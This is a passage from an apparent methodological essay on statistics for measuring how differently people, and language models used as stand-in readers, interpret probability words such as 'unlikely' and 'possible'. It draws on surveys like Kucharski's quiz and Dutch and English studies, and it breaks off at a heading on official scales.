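Some readings are choices or paraphrases, and subtracting one from another makes no sense. A reader who thinks "30 percent" refers to patients and one who thinks it refers to sexual encounters have no numerical distance between them. *Entropy* measures how evenly readers are divided among such categories. If a share *p*ₖ of readers chooses category *k*,

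entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

The result is in bits. It is 0 if everyone chooses the same category, 0.47 if readers split 90 to 10 between two categories, and 1 if they split evenly.

Entropy works badly for percentages because it doesn't depend on how far apart they are. The six readings of "unlikely" are all different, and so are the six readings of "possible", so both words have an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. A word that people read as 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23 would have the same entropy. Grouping the readings into bands helps distinguish that word from the other two, but not "unlikely" from "possible". In bands 20 points wide, the readings of both words split three, two and one, for an entropy of 1.46 bits each.

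Belem and colleagues' main measure, *proportional agreement*, also depends on exact matches. The score of a response, given in steps of five, is the share of people's readings of that word that are identical to it:

proportional agreement of response *k* to word *w* = *P*(*k* | *w*)

This measure is the chance that a response matches a reading drawn at random from the group. Belem and colleagues average it over responses and then over the 14 expressions. The highest possible score for an expression is the share of people who gave the most common reading, since no response can match more people than that. These maximum scores averaged 27.6 percent.

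Individual people scored 17.6 percent, which is 64 percent of the ceiling. Their responses follow the distribution *P*, so their average score for a word is Σ*P*(*k* | *w*)², the chance that two randomly drawn readings of the word are the same. A score of 17.6 percent therefore means that more than four in five pairs of readings differed by at least one step. Random responses scored 5.1 percent, close to the 1 in 21 expected with 21 options.

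A raw score is hard to interpret without the ceiling, which varies widely between words. Several language models scored 60.6 percent on "almost certain", so at least that share of people's readings must have fallen on one value. No model scored above 15.4 percent on "possible", so a score of 15 percent is excellent for that word but poor for "almost certain".

The measure also gives no credit for near misses. With the six imaginary readings of "unlikely" as the reference, a response of 25 scores 0 because nobody wrote exactly 25, while 40, the most extreme reading, scores 1/6. A model that always gives the most common answer gets the top score, even though a population of such models would show no disagreement. Gemini, at 25.4 percent, did better than the average person for roughly this reason. Belem and colleagues acknowledge that the measure penalises responses away from the peak, and they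 also compare whole distributions.

### Whether two words mean different things

A writer choosing between "unlikely" and "possible" may want to know whether readers will notice the difference. The overlap between the two reader distributions is the share they have in common:

overlap = Σ min(*p*ₖ, *q*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the shares of readers who give response *k* to each word. An overlap of 1 means the distributions are identical, and an overlap of 0 means they share no values. Both words have one reading each at 5, 10 and 40, so their overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. This measure again relies on exact matches, so a researcher has to group the numbers into bands first. Otherwise, if everyone had read "possible" as one point higher, the overlap would drop to zero.

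The *Wasserstein distance* doesn't have this problem. It is the smallest average distance that the readings in one set would have to move to match the other set. If the sets are the same size, you can sort each one, pair the readings in order, and average the gaps. Here the gaps are 0, 0, 25, 25, 20 and 20, so the distance is 15 points. In Belem and colleagues' data, a single person's answers were about 12 points from the group's readings by this measure, and random answers were about 28 points away.

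It can also help to compare one reader of "possible" with one reader of "unlikely". Of the 36 pairings, the reader of "possible" gives the higher number in 24, the reader of "unlikely" does in 9, and they tie in 3. So if one chatbot user reads "unlikely" and another reads "possible", there is a one in four chance that the first thinks the risk is larger.

### One coefficient for many texts

Researchers who collect readings of many words or sentences often report a single coefficient of agreement. A popular choice is the intraclass correlation. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here, the variance of interest is the variance between words, and the rest is the variance between people reading the same word. A value near 1 means that a reading depends almost entirely on the word, and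 a value near 0 means that it depends almost entirely on the reader.

The simplest version needs two quantities. *W* is the average variance within a word. *B* is the variance of the words' means multiplied by *k*, the number of readers per word. Then

intraclass correlation = (*B* − *W*) / [*B* + (*k* − 1)*W*]

The variances within "unlikely" and "possible" are 170 and 500, so their average, *W*, is 335. The two means, 20 and 35, have a variance of 112.5, and multiplying that by the six readers gives *B* = 675. The intraclass correlation is (675 − 335) / (675 + 5 × 335) = 0.14, which is very low.

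Now suppose the researcher adds "impossible", which everyone reads as 0, and "certain", which everyone reads as 100. The four means are now 0, 20, 35 and 100, so *B* rises to 11,237.5. *W* falls to 167.5 because the two new words have no variance. The intraclass correlation becomes 0.92.

Everyone's earlier readings are unchanged, so two readers of "unlikely" still differ by 16 points on average, and 8 pairs in 15 still fall on opposite sides of 25 percent. The coefficient rose mainly because the words cover a wider range, not because readers agreed perfectly on the two new ones. If *W* had stayed at 335, the coefficient would still have been 0.84.

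*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found the same effect in real data. Six AI judges graded answers to 24 exam questions. The intraclass correlation was only 0.47 for the six questions with no published marking criteria, against 0.94 or more for the others. Yet the judges' marks for the same answer to those six questions were 8 percent of full marks apart, about the same as for two groups of questions with coefficients of 0.94 and 0.95. The coefficient was lower because it depends on how much marks vary between answers, and all the answers to those six questions got similar marks.

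Lin also made two artificial answer sheets, one blank and one with official answers. The judges graded both almost perfectly, and Lin left them out of the agreement statistics because they would have inflated the results. A researcher who studies hedges should likewise leave out "impossible" and "certain", or at least report the coefficient without them.

A narrow range of texts has the opposite effect. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a demonstration based on reviews of grant proposals. When only proposals of similar quality are included, the estimated agreement among reviewers is often zero, even when agreement over the full range is adequate. Using only moderately hedged chatbot answers would probably lower the estimate in the same way.

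The formula above ignores who gave which reading. In the example, the person with the lowest number for "unlikely" also has the lowest for "possible", and the order of all six people is the same for both words. Another version of the intraclass correlation takes this into account:

absolute agreement = (*B* − *E*) / [*B* + (*k* − 1)*E* + (*k*/*n*)(*C* − *E*)]

*C* is the variance of the readers' own means multiplied by *n*, the number of words, and *E* is the variance left after accounting for both words and readers. With *C* at 600 and *E* at 70, the result for the two original words is 0.23. Dropping the last term in the denominator gives a *consistency* version, which ignores whether some people read every word higher or lower than others do, and raises the result to 0.59. Adding "impossible" and "certain" raises the absolute version to 0.92 as well. Liljequist and colleagues recommend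 calculating all three versions. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, as it is here, some raters give systematically higher numbers than others and the simplest version is misleading.

### Krippendorff's alpha

*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement within texts to the disagreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

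alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

For numerical readings, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two readings of the same text, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two readings in the dataset. An alpha of 0 therefore means that two readings of the same text are, on average, as far apart as any two readings in the dataset.

For "unlikely" and "possible", *D*ₒ is 670 and *D*ₑ is 732, so alpha is 0.08. When "impossible" and "certain" are added, alpha rises to 0.90. Alpha behaves like the intraclass correlation because, as Hughes shows, both estimate the same quantity under a standard statistical model, though the estimates differ somewhat in small samples.

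Alpha can be calculated with missing data, which is useful when each reader sees only some of the sentences. It also works for categories and rankings if we replace the squared difference with another rule. For categories, two readings are 0 apart if they match and 1 apart if they don't. In Krippendorff's own example, four observers assign values from 1 to 5 to twelve items. Alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as categories, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as numbers. It is lowest for categories because most of the mismatches are between neighbouring values, which the rule for categories counts as complete disagreements.

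Neither the intraclass correlation nor alpha can measure disagreement about a single answer. With one text there is no variance between texts, so the intraclass correlation is undefined. Alpha is exactly 0, because the readings of that text are the whole dataset and *D*ₒ equals *D*ₑ. This is true whether six people's numbers all fall between 18 and 23 or are scattered from 0 to 100. Measuring how differently people read one answer therefore requires a measure of spread.

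With paraphrases, one also has to check whether a coefficient describes agreement among the readers or among the people judging their paraphrases. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, asked three graduate students to explain 100 slang-filled messages from cybercrime chats. Three other students judged whether each explanation matched a reference. Alpha was 0.54, but it measured agreement among the judges, not how much the explanations differed from one another. The students who interpreted the messages without any context matched the reference for fewer than 3 messages in 100 on average.

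### Fitting a beta distribution

Instead of summarising readings with one number, a researcher can fit a curve to them. The usual choice for values between 0 and 1 is the beta distribution, whose height at *x* is proportional to

*x*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(*b* − 1)

The mean of a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The sum *a* + *b* is the *concentration*, which rises as readers agree more closely. When the mean is 0.5, the curve is flat at a concentration of 2, peaks at 0 and 1 for lower values, and peaks in the middle for higher ones.

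The simplest way to fit the curve is the method of moments, which picks the beta distribution with the same mean *m* and variance *v* as the readings. The variance of a beta distribution is *m*(1 − *m*)/(concentration + 1), so

concentration = *m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1

and then *a* = *m* × concentration and *b* = (1 − *m*) × concentration.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the readings of "unlikely" have a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.017. The concentration is 0.16/0.017 − 1 = 8.4, so *a* is 1.68 and *b* is 6.73. For "possible", with a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.05, the concentration is only 3.55.

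The concentration depends on the mean of the readings as well as their spread. The readings of "unlikely" averaged 20 percent and had a concentration of 8.4. With the same standard deviation but a mean of 50 percent, their concentration would have been 13.7. Comparisons of concentration are safest between texts with similar means.

A beta curve also can't represent two separate groups of readers unless they are at opposite ends of the scale. The curve for "possible" peaks at about 16 percent, even though there are no readings between 10 and 40 percent.

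The formula fails when the variance is zero, because the concentration becomes infinite, and when the variance is too large for any beta distribution. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* fits these curves to nine scores per answer from language models standing in for readers. When the formula fails, the paper keeps the mean and sets the concentration to the number of scores.

This can produce odd results. Nine identical scores of 20 percent get a concentration of 9, hardly more than the 8.4 for the six scattered readers. If one of the nine scores had been 21, the ordinary formula would have applied and given a concentration of more than 14,000. If three of six readers write 0 and three write 100, the variance is too large for the ordinary formula, so the fallback gives a concentration of 6 and a single hump at 50 percent. Six readers who all write 50 get the same curve. An even split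 between 0 and 100 must be rare, but unanimous scores are common enough when people or models answer in round numbers. A researcher who relies on concentrations should handle unanimous scores separately.

### Choosing a statistic and a number of readers

For a single answer that doesn't bear on a particular decision, the mean difference between two readers is probably the best single figure, since anyone can understand it. The interquartile range is safer if some readers may have been careless. Either should come with a plot. If the answer bears on a decision with a known cut-off, such as the risk above which doctors stop a drug, threshold disagreement is more useful than any general measure of spread. Entropy suits choices and sorted paraphrases, and overlap helps in choosing between two wordings. A beta curve is convenient when a later calculation needs a full distribution and the readings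 have only one peak.

The intraclass correlation and alpha are better suited to finding out whether readings can be used to tell texts apart. A researcher who plans to rank a thousand answers by how confident they sound needs a high coefficient, but the coefficient is little help in comparing disagreement between two studies that used different texts. *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, a paper about British medical exams, similarly argues that when all the candidates have passed an earlier exam, and so fall within a narrow range, the typical error in a mark is a better guide to the exam's quality than a reliability coefficient. The nearest equivalent to that error here is the standard deviation of readings within a text.

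All of these figures are estimates, and they are rough when there are few readers. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is *s*/√*n* for a mean, where *s* is the standard deviation. For the standard deviation, it is about *s*/√[2(*n* − 1)] if the readings roughly follow a bell curve. For threshold disagreement, it is about 2|1 − 2*p*| × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], but this approximation fails when *p* is close to one half. Here are the approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for a word with a standard deviation of 13 and a third of its readers above the threshold.

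| Readers | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 13 |
| 25 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 6 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 400 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2 |

With five readers per sentence, as in Tao and colleagues' dataset, the standard error of the standard deviation is about 35 percent of its value, so it would be hard to tell which of two sentences divides people more. Halving that error takes about four times as many readers. Averaging the spread over thousands of sentences gives a much more reliable figure. More readers won't help if they come from the wrong population, such as 400 crowd workers in a study about patients.

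For statistics without a simple formula, researchers use the *bootstrap*. They draw a new sample of the same size from their data, with replacement, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The range of the middle 95 percent of the results is a 95 percent confidence interval. For Krippendorff's twelve items, Hughes gets an alpha of 0.74 with an interval from 0.46 to 1.00. Leaving out one item, to which four observers each gave a different rating, raises alpha to 0.86.

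The width of a bootstrap interval depends on what one redraws. Hughes redraws whole items, and Lin redraws whole questions, because grades for the same question are not independent. To generalise to other readers, one should redraw people. Belem and colleagues' participants each read every expression twice, and someone who reads "unlikely" as 40 the first time will probably give a similar number the second time. Treating the two readings as if they came from different people would make the intervals too narrow. Even specialised software can get the intervals wrong. In Hughes's simulations, another bootstrap procedure for alpha produced "95 percent" intervals that contained the true value only 74 percent of the time.

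## Where the disagreement comes from

The six readings of "unlikely" have a standard deviation of 13 points. The readers may each have a settled but different idea of what the word means, or they may share one idea and some of them answered carelessly. They may also agree on the word's meaning but hold different beliefs about livers. A writer can fix some of these problems with better wording but not others, so it helps to know how much each one contributes to the spread.

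### The parts of a reading

*Generalizability theory*, a branch of measurement theory, divides the variance in a set of scores among its possible causes. For readings of probability words, the model is

reading = overall mean + phrase + reader + context + (phrase × reader) + (phrase × context) + (reader × context) + (phrase × reader × context) + error

Every term after the mean raises or lowers a reading by some number of points. The terms in brackets are interactions, which are effects that appear only in particular combinations. Statisticians call the variance of each term a *variance component*.

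| Term | Example | What a study needs to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | People read "possible" as higher than "unlikely" | Several phrases, with the same readers and contexts |
| Reader | Ana gives low numbers to everything | Several phrases and contexts per reader |
| Context | Every phrase gets a higher number for headaches than for liver damage | Several contexts, with the same readers and phrases |
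| Phrase × reader | Ana reads "possible" unusually low, but no other phrase | Several phrases per reader, each in several contexts |
| Phrase × context | The subject affects "possible" more than "unlikely" | Several phrases, each in several contexts |
| Reader × context | A nurse gives unusually high numbers, but only about drugs | Several contexts per reader, each with several phrases |
| All three | The nurse reads "possible" unusually high, but only about drugs | Repeat readings of the same sentences |
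| Error | Ana writes 10, and an hour later 15 for the same sentence | Repeat readings of the same sentences |

When everyone reads the same text, only error and the terms that include the reader can make them disagree. If liver damage sounds rarer than headaches to everyone by the same amount, all six readers of the liver sentence lower their numbers by that amount, and the differences between them stay the same.

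### Asking twice

Suppose the six people who read "unlikely" as 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 see the sentence again the next day and write 10, 10, 10, 25, 25 and 40. The error variance is the sum of the squared changes divided by twice the number of people, or 100/12, which is about 8. The variance of each person's average of the two readings is 155. Averaging two readings leaves half of the error variance, so the variance between the readers themselves is 155 − 4 = 151. Stable differences between people therefore account for 95 percent of the variance of a single reading.

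If the readers had instead written 25, 30, 5, 10, 15 and 35 on the second day, the error variance would have been 104 and the variance between readers 40. Stable differences would then have accounted for only 28 percent of the total variance.

The first day's readings are the same in both cases. A researcher who asked each person only once would report a standard deviation of 13 for either group and could not tell whether its members had different vocabularies or were mostly guessing.

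Recruiting more people doesn't show whether an unusual answer is a slip or how that person usually reads the phrase. Thousands of people took Kucharski's quiz, but each gave only one number per phrase, so someone's unusual number for "probable" could be either. Belem and colleagues asked about each expression twice, but in different sentences, so a change in someone's answer could come from the sentence.

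### More readers or more sentences

Ana, Ben and Cleo each read three sentences that contain "unlikely".

| | Liver damage | Headache | Rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Ben | 15 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| Cleo | 20 | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| Average | 15 | 25 | 35 | 25 |

If the effects of reader and sentence simply added up, each reading would equal the reader's average plus the sentence's average minus the overall average. For Ana and liver damage, that would be 15 + 15 − 25 = 5. Ana wrote 10, which leaves 5 points unexplained. The squares of all nine leftovers add up to 100. Dividing by 4, which is (3 − 1) × (3 − 1), gives a leftover variance of 25.

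The three readers' averages have a variance of 100. Each average covers three readings, so that figure includes a third of the leftover variance of 25. Subtracting it gives a reader component of 100 − 25/3 = 91.7. The sentence component is also 91.7. The leftover variance may come from slips or from an interaction, since Cleo's numbers change more with the subject than Ana's do. Only repeat readings could show which.

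Readings of the same sentence have an average variance of 91.7 + 25 = 116.7, while all nine readings pooled have a variance of 162.5. A researcher who pools readings from different sentences will therefore overstate how much people disagree about a single sentence.

The components can also help a researcher plan a larger study. If every reader sees every sentence, the uncertainty in the overall average is

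variance of the average = reader component / readers + sentence component / sentences + leftover variance / (readers × sentences)

Here is the standard error, in points, for four ways to spend 100 readings on finding the average meaning of "unlikely".

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 readers, all with the same sentence | 9.6 |
| 10 readers, each with the same 10 sentences | 4.3 |
| 1 reader, 100 sentences | 9.6 |
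| 100 readers, each with a different sentence | 1.4 |

In the first design, the standard error would stay at 9.6 even with a million readers, because one sentence may not show how people read the word in other sentences. But if the researcher only cares about the liver sentence, its effect is part of what they want to measure, so the standard error is only 1.1 with 100 readers. Adding sentences about rain would not help.

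The last design gives the best average but cannot show where disagreement comes from. No two readings share a reader or a sentence, so any difference between them could come from either.

### Personal vocabularies

Few early studies could separate stable differences between people from occasional slips. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) name three that could, including *Consistency in interpretation of probabilistic phrases* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1985). In these studies, each person gave a phrase fairly consistent numbers, but those numbers differed a lot from person to person. The curves from the spinner experiment by Rapoport and colleagues show the same pattern.

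If people have stable vocabularies, it should be possible to translate between them. *Inter-personal Communication of Precise and Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (Budescu and Karelitz, 2003) reports four experiments with 128 students. In most cases the students chose 5 to 11 phrases they tended to use themselves. They rated how well each phrase fitted eleven probabilities from 0 to 1, which gave a membership function for each phrase. Then they judged how likely a dart was to hit the shaded part of a circle, sometimes using a number and sometimes one of their phrases.

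To translate one student's phrase, Budescu and Karelitz looked for the closest phrase in another student's vocabulary. They measured closeness in two ways:

distance between curves = ∫ |μ₁(*p*) − μ₂(*p*)| d*p*

distance between peaks = |peak₁ − peak₂|

Here μ₁(*p*) and μ₂(*p*) are the heights of the two curves at probability *p*. Suppose one student's curve for "poor chance" peaks at 15 percent. Another student's curve for "doubtful" also peaks at 15 percent, and their curve for "unlikely" peaks at 30 percent. By the second measure, "poor chance" translates to "doubtful".

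The table shows how often two students gave the same response to the same circle.

| Experiment | Same phrase, untranslated | Same phrase, matched by curve | Same phrase, matched by peak | Same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| 2 | 4% | 22% | 19% | 36% |
| 3 | 4% | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| 4 | 6% | 34% | 35% | 40% |

Translation made agreement about five to nine times as common. *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"* (Karelitz and Budescu, 2004) likewise found in three studies that every conversion method significantly reduced errors. Matching by peak worked nearly as well as matching by curve, so asking people for one best number per phrase may be enough.

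The untranslated figures exaggerate the problem, though. If one student says "very unlikely" and another "highly unlikely", that counts as a failure, but neither would mislead the other. The last column isn't a strict upper limit either, because the students had 21 numbers to choose from and far fewer phrases.

Even with numbers, two people looking at the same circle usually gave different answers. Budescu and Karelitz described each student's habits with a single parameter, α:

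log[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = α × log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + error

In this equation, *p* is the true probability and *q* is the student's estimate. A student with an α of 1 has no bias, and one with a lower α gives estimates too close to 50 percent. With an α of 0.55, for example, a student estimates a 20 percent chance as 32 percent. Half of the students had an α between 0.55 and 0.98, 35 percent had one almost exactly at 1, and the rest were above 1. In the two experiments where students judged every circle twice, α varied much more between students than within the same student.

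Some of the apparent disagreement about "unlikely" may therefore be disagreement about how to use percentages. If two readers picture the same slice of a circle, one could write 20 and the other 32. This is probably a minor source of disagreement for most people, since a personal α significantly improved the fit for only a quarter of the students. A researcher can check for this by showing readers a few shaded circles along with the sentences.

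People aren't perfectly consistent with themselves either. When a student gave several circles the same number, they used an average of 1.8 different phrases for them. The peak of a student's curve for a phrase also typically differed by almost 10 points from the average number they gave the circles they described with that phrase. So a 10-point gap between two people's readings is, by itself, weak evidence that they understand a word differently.

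### How common and how serious the event is

People read the same word as a higher probability when the event is more common. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (1986), Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox asked professional weather forecasters to interpret statements about medical situations. In a second experiment, students read pairs of forecasts on similar subjects, where a separate group had judged one event more likely to begin with than the other. The base rate strongly affected how people read neutral terms such as "possible" and higher ones such as "usually". It may not affect "unlikely" as much.

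People who read the same answer have different beliefs about the same base rate, so they can interpret the answer differently even when they agree on what its words mean. Suppose two people both take "possible" to mean 40 percent when they know nothing about the subject, and both average that with their estimate of the base rate. If one thinks liver damage affects 2 percent of patients on such drugs and the other thinks 30 percent, they will read "liver damage is possible" as 21 and 35 percent, a difference of 14 points.

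Severity seems to raise readings too. Ulmer and colleagues cite an experiment by Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, though the two conditions were equally common. Matching them was important because serious conditions are often rarer, which would lower the readings and could hide an effect of severity. Ulmer and colleagues also cite Weber and Hilton (1990) and Harris and Corner (2011) for the same result with base rates controlled.

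Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that readers sensibly allow for the speaker's politeness. Teigen describes doctors who say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. A patient who suspects this will assume the probability is higher than "possibly" suggests.

Alternatively, readers may lean towards the higher number because underestimating a serious danger is a worse mistake than overestimating it. Researchers could compare the two explanations by using disasters that nobody would need to describe gently, such as a flood on an uninhabited island. If people still read "possible" as more likely for a severe flood than for a mild one, politeness can't fully explain the difference.

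According to Teigen, patients often recognise a doctor's understatement, but those who take it literally can be misled. Patients can therefore understand the same sentence differently. People may be even more divided over a chatbot's answer, because some will assume that it softens bad news and others will assume that a machine has no reason to.

### What readers already believe

Readers may also confuse a speaker's beliefs with their own knowledge. For their trivia experiment, Belem and colleagues turned 30 easy questions into true and false statements, such as "the capital city of Peru is Lima", and had a fictional speaker call each one "likely", "doubtful" and so on. Participants again had to estimate how probable the speaker thought each statement was.

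People's average proportional agreement with the readings from the first experiment fell only from 17.6 to 16.7 percent, while the ten language models in the study fell by an average of 4.3 points from a similar starting level. The six best models gave numbers that were 7 points lower on average for false statements than for true ones, and for "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller gap.

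ChatGPT made a similar mistake in ordinary writing. Belem and colleagues asked it for headlines about two invented studies, both of which described their findings as "probable". When the finding was that humans are the main cause of climate change, the headline said scientists "conclude" this, but when the finding was that early vaccination increases the chances of autism, the headline mentioned only a "possible link".

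These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Still, researchers who use a language model as a simulated reader should check that it gives the same word the same number whether or not it rates the claim as true.

The small effect in people is reassuring for studies that ask about the speaker's view, but the effect may not stay small in medicine. Few people have strong feelings about the capital of Peru, and the question reminded participants to think about the speaker. Van der Bles and colleagues list audience characteristics that could affect how people respond to uncertainty, including whether the topic is contested or emotional for them and whether they trust the source. Someone who has had liver disease, or who distrusts drug companies, might find it harder to set their own opinion aside.

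### Language and numeracy

The students in Budescu and Karelitz's fourth experiment were native speakers of French, German, Spanish, Russian or Turkish. They put their own phrases into English, and their agreement before curve matching was 6 percent, no lower than in the other three experiments, where most students were native English speakers. Matching their curves raised it to about 35 percent, so the method works across languages. These results are weak evidence that language makes no difference, because the students were at an American university and the experiments differed in other ways. Belem and colleagues warn that "probable" and "very likely" may differ significantly in meaning between English and Chinese.

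People with low numeracy, or skill with numbers, may misinterpret percentages in the text, as Ulmer and colleagues note, and they may also struggle to express their own reading as a percentage. If someone writes 50 for "unlikely" because they aren't sure what to put, the researcher will record an extreme reading of the word. Asking for a choice or a paraphrase as well would help catch this. But a good grasp of probability doesn't make people agree on what probability words mean, and statisticians' readings of them vary widely too.

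### What better wording can change

Rewording helps most when people have different settled meanings for a word. The writer of the liver sentence can replace "possible but unlikely" with a phrase that people read more uniformly, or with a number.

Different beliefs about the base rate are harder to deal with, but the writer can state the rate in the answer. "Liver damage is rare with drugs of this kind, and this one seems no worse" gives all readers the same starting point, although they may interpret "rare" differently, just as they do "unlikely". Saying where the estimate comes from can make it look less like reassurance to readers who suspect the writer is being tactful.

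The writer can do little to prevent slips, though a shorter answer may help. People's habits with percentages are a problem for the researcher, who can ask for another kind of response.

No wording will make people with different beliefs about the world come to the same conclusion. Budescu and Karelitz give the example of anti-smoking activists and tobacco lobbyists who read a new study of second-hand smoke. The two groups start with different opinions and differ over the study's quality, so they would disagree about the danger even if they understood every sentence the same way.

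Budescu and Karelitz also propose software that would translate each person's probability phrases into the other person's vocabulary during a conversation. A chatbot is well suited to this because it already writes a separate answer for each user. It would first need to learn the user's vocabulary, and the method used in the experiments takes eleven ratings per phrase, or 110 ratings for ten phrases. Budescu and Karelitz had not yet tested whether translating phrases improves people's decisions.

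## Probability words: how far readers disagree, and whether adding numbers helps

Until chatbots can learn each user's vocabulary, they have to choose words by how people in general read them. Before running the quiz, Kucharski could find no open dataset on how people read probability phrases that covered much more than a hundred people. In the quiz, 5,174 people each gave a number for all 19 phrases. Thimons (2026) tabulated the results in *Tidy Tuesday*. Here are the figures for eight of the phrases, in percent.

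| Phrase | Median | Standard deviation | Middle 80 percent of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 | 5.8 | 90 to 99 |
| Highly likely | 90 | 10.9 | 75 to 95 |
| Likely | 75 | 10.3 | 60 to 85 |
| Realistic possibility | 60 | 20.5 | 25 to 80 |
| About even | 50 | 3.7 | 50 to 50 |
| Could happen | 40 | 18.2 | 15 to 60 |
| Unlikely | 20 | 11.3 | 5 to 30 |
| Highly unlikely | 5 | 12.4 | 1 to 20 |

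The six imaginary readers of the liver sentence are fairly realistic. Their readings of "unlikely" had a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 13, compared with 19 and 11.3 for real readers. If readings roughly follow a bell curve, two random readers differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, which is 13 points for "unlikely" and 23 for "realistic possibility".

People agree well in percentage points about phrases near the ends of the scale, as Thimons concludes, but a few points matter more there. At least one reader in ten put "almost certain" at 90 percent or below, and at least one in ten put it at 99 percent or above, so the first group sees at least a 10 percent chance that the event won't happen and the second sees at most 1 percent. For "highly unlikely", the same comparison gives 1 percent and 20 percent, which is a large difference if the event is liver damage.

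"Highly unlikely" also has a larger standard deviation than "unlikely", even though most of its readings lie closer together. This is probably because a few people misread it as "highly likely". If everyone else's answers had a standard deviation of 8, about 1.4 percent of people writing 90 would be enough to raise it above 12. Thimons's table includes every answer, whereas Kucharski, to deal with such misreadings, removes any answer more than four standard deviations from the phrase's mean. Tao and colleagues' cut-off of one standard deviation is much stricter.

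The people who took the quiz about probability words chose to do so, and they weren't typical. Most were native English speakers, and many were highly educated. But answers differed little between the groups that took part. All else equal, Americans gave numbers about 1.03 times as high as Britons did, such as 20.6 instead of 20.

### Stable averages, scattered readers

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, pooled 20 studies of 52 expressions. The readers included students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. Although the studies used different questions and contexts, the averages for most expressions varied only modestly between studies. Mosteller and Youtz thought this made the expressions promising candidates for standard definitions.

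They also found that adding "very" to a word roughly halves its distance from 0 or 100, whichever end it leans towards. The quiz results for "highly" fit this rule closely. "Likely" averaged 72.6, so the rule predicts 86.3 for "highly likely", and the actual average was 85.3. For "highly unlikely", the rule predicts 9.5, and the average was 9.2.

But averages can be stable even when readers disagree. With 100 readers and a standard deviation of 11 points, the standard error of the mean is 1.1 points. Two studies of that size would usually get averages within two or three points of each other, while two people in either study would typically differ by about 12 points.

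"Possible" was an exception. Some respondents took it literally, so that it could cover any percentage from 0 to 100, while others associated it with rare events, as in "barely possible". The average therefore depends on how many people from each group are in the sample. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of how language models read such words, nevertheless lists "possible" among five expressions consistent enough to form the basis of standard scales. The other four, "likely", "unlikely", "very likely" and "very unlikely", are much safer choices.

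Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, surveyed 881 native Dutch speakers about 29 phrases. They put the phrases into twelve bland sentences, such as "It is likely that this hotel is fully booked", and participants moved a slider to show the probability that the hotel was full. Strictly, this measures the reader's own estimate rather than the speaker's, but the two probably differ little here because few participants would have had strong opinions about an unnamed hotel.

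For most phrases, the readings spanned 30 to 40 percentage points. Some ranges were wider, such as 40 to 95 percent for the Dutch equivalent of "probable" and 20 to 70 percent for "possible". For "always", "certain", "never" and "impossible", the readings spanned only about 15 points.

Some of this spread arises because people read the phrases in different sentences. The average reading of a phrase differed by up to 25 points between contexts, although no context consistently raised or lowered the numbers. So people who all read the same sentence would probably disagree somewhat less than these ranges suggest.

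The sample included 226 people who were statisticians or did statistical analyses at least monthly. For every phrase, their average was within four points of the average for the other 655 participants. The 226 also disagreed widely among themselves, so working with probabilities doesn't seem to make people agree on what the phrases mean. They may have read extreme phrases such as "very likely" slightly more extremely than the others did. Most of the other participants were also highly educated, and Willems and colleagues expect a more varied sample would have disagreed even more.

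Willems and colleagues conclude that a table translating Dutch phrases into numbers is infeasible, even for a single group such as statisticians. They count Mosteller and Youtz among the researchers who came to doubt such tables, but Mosteller and Youtz planned to offer standard definitions as their next step. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a table can predict a group's average reading quite well and still be 20 points off for an individual reader.

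### Order and opposites

People agree more about which of two phrases means a higher probability than about what number either one stands for. In Kucharski's quiz, nobody thought that "almost no chance" conveyed a higher probability than "will happen".

The agreement disappears when phrases are close in meaning. People split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more probable, and both have a median of 40. Switching from one to the other will therefore not convey a slightly higher risk.

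Lichtenstein and Newman found that opposite probability words aren't symmetrical, meaning their averages don't add up to 100, and later results show the same. Their averages for the English words "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 90. In the Dutch survey, the averages were 75 and 16, which add up to 91, and those in Kucharski's quiz add up to just under 92.

Some pairs come closer to 100, such as "very likely" and "very unlikely", which add up to 97 in the Dutch survey. "Certain" and "uncertain" are much further off. Nearly everyone puts "certain" close to 100 percent, but people put "uncertain" between about 20 and 50, so many people's totals are around 150. The strict opposite of "certain" would be "impossible", whereas something "uncertain" might well happen.

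Readers may infer different probabilities depending on which side of a risk the writer describes. If a chatbot writes that a patient is "likely" to avoid a complication, a reader who takes "likely" to mean 75 percent will infer a 25 percent chance of the complication. If it writes that the complication is "unlikely", the average reading is 16 percent. The chatbot could use either wording for the same probability.

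### Official scales

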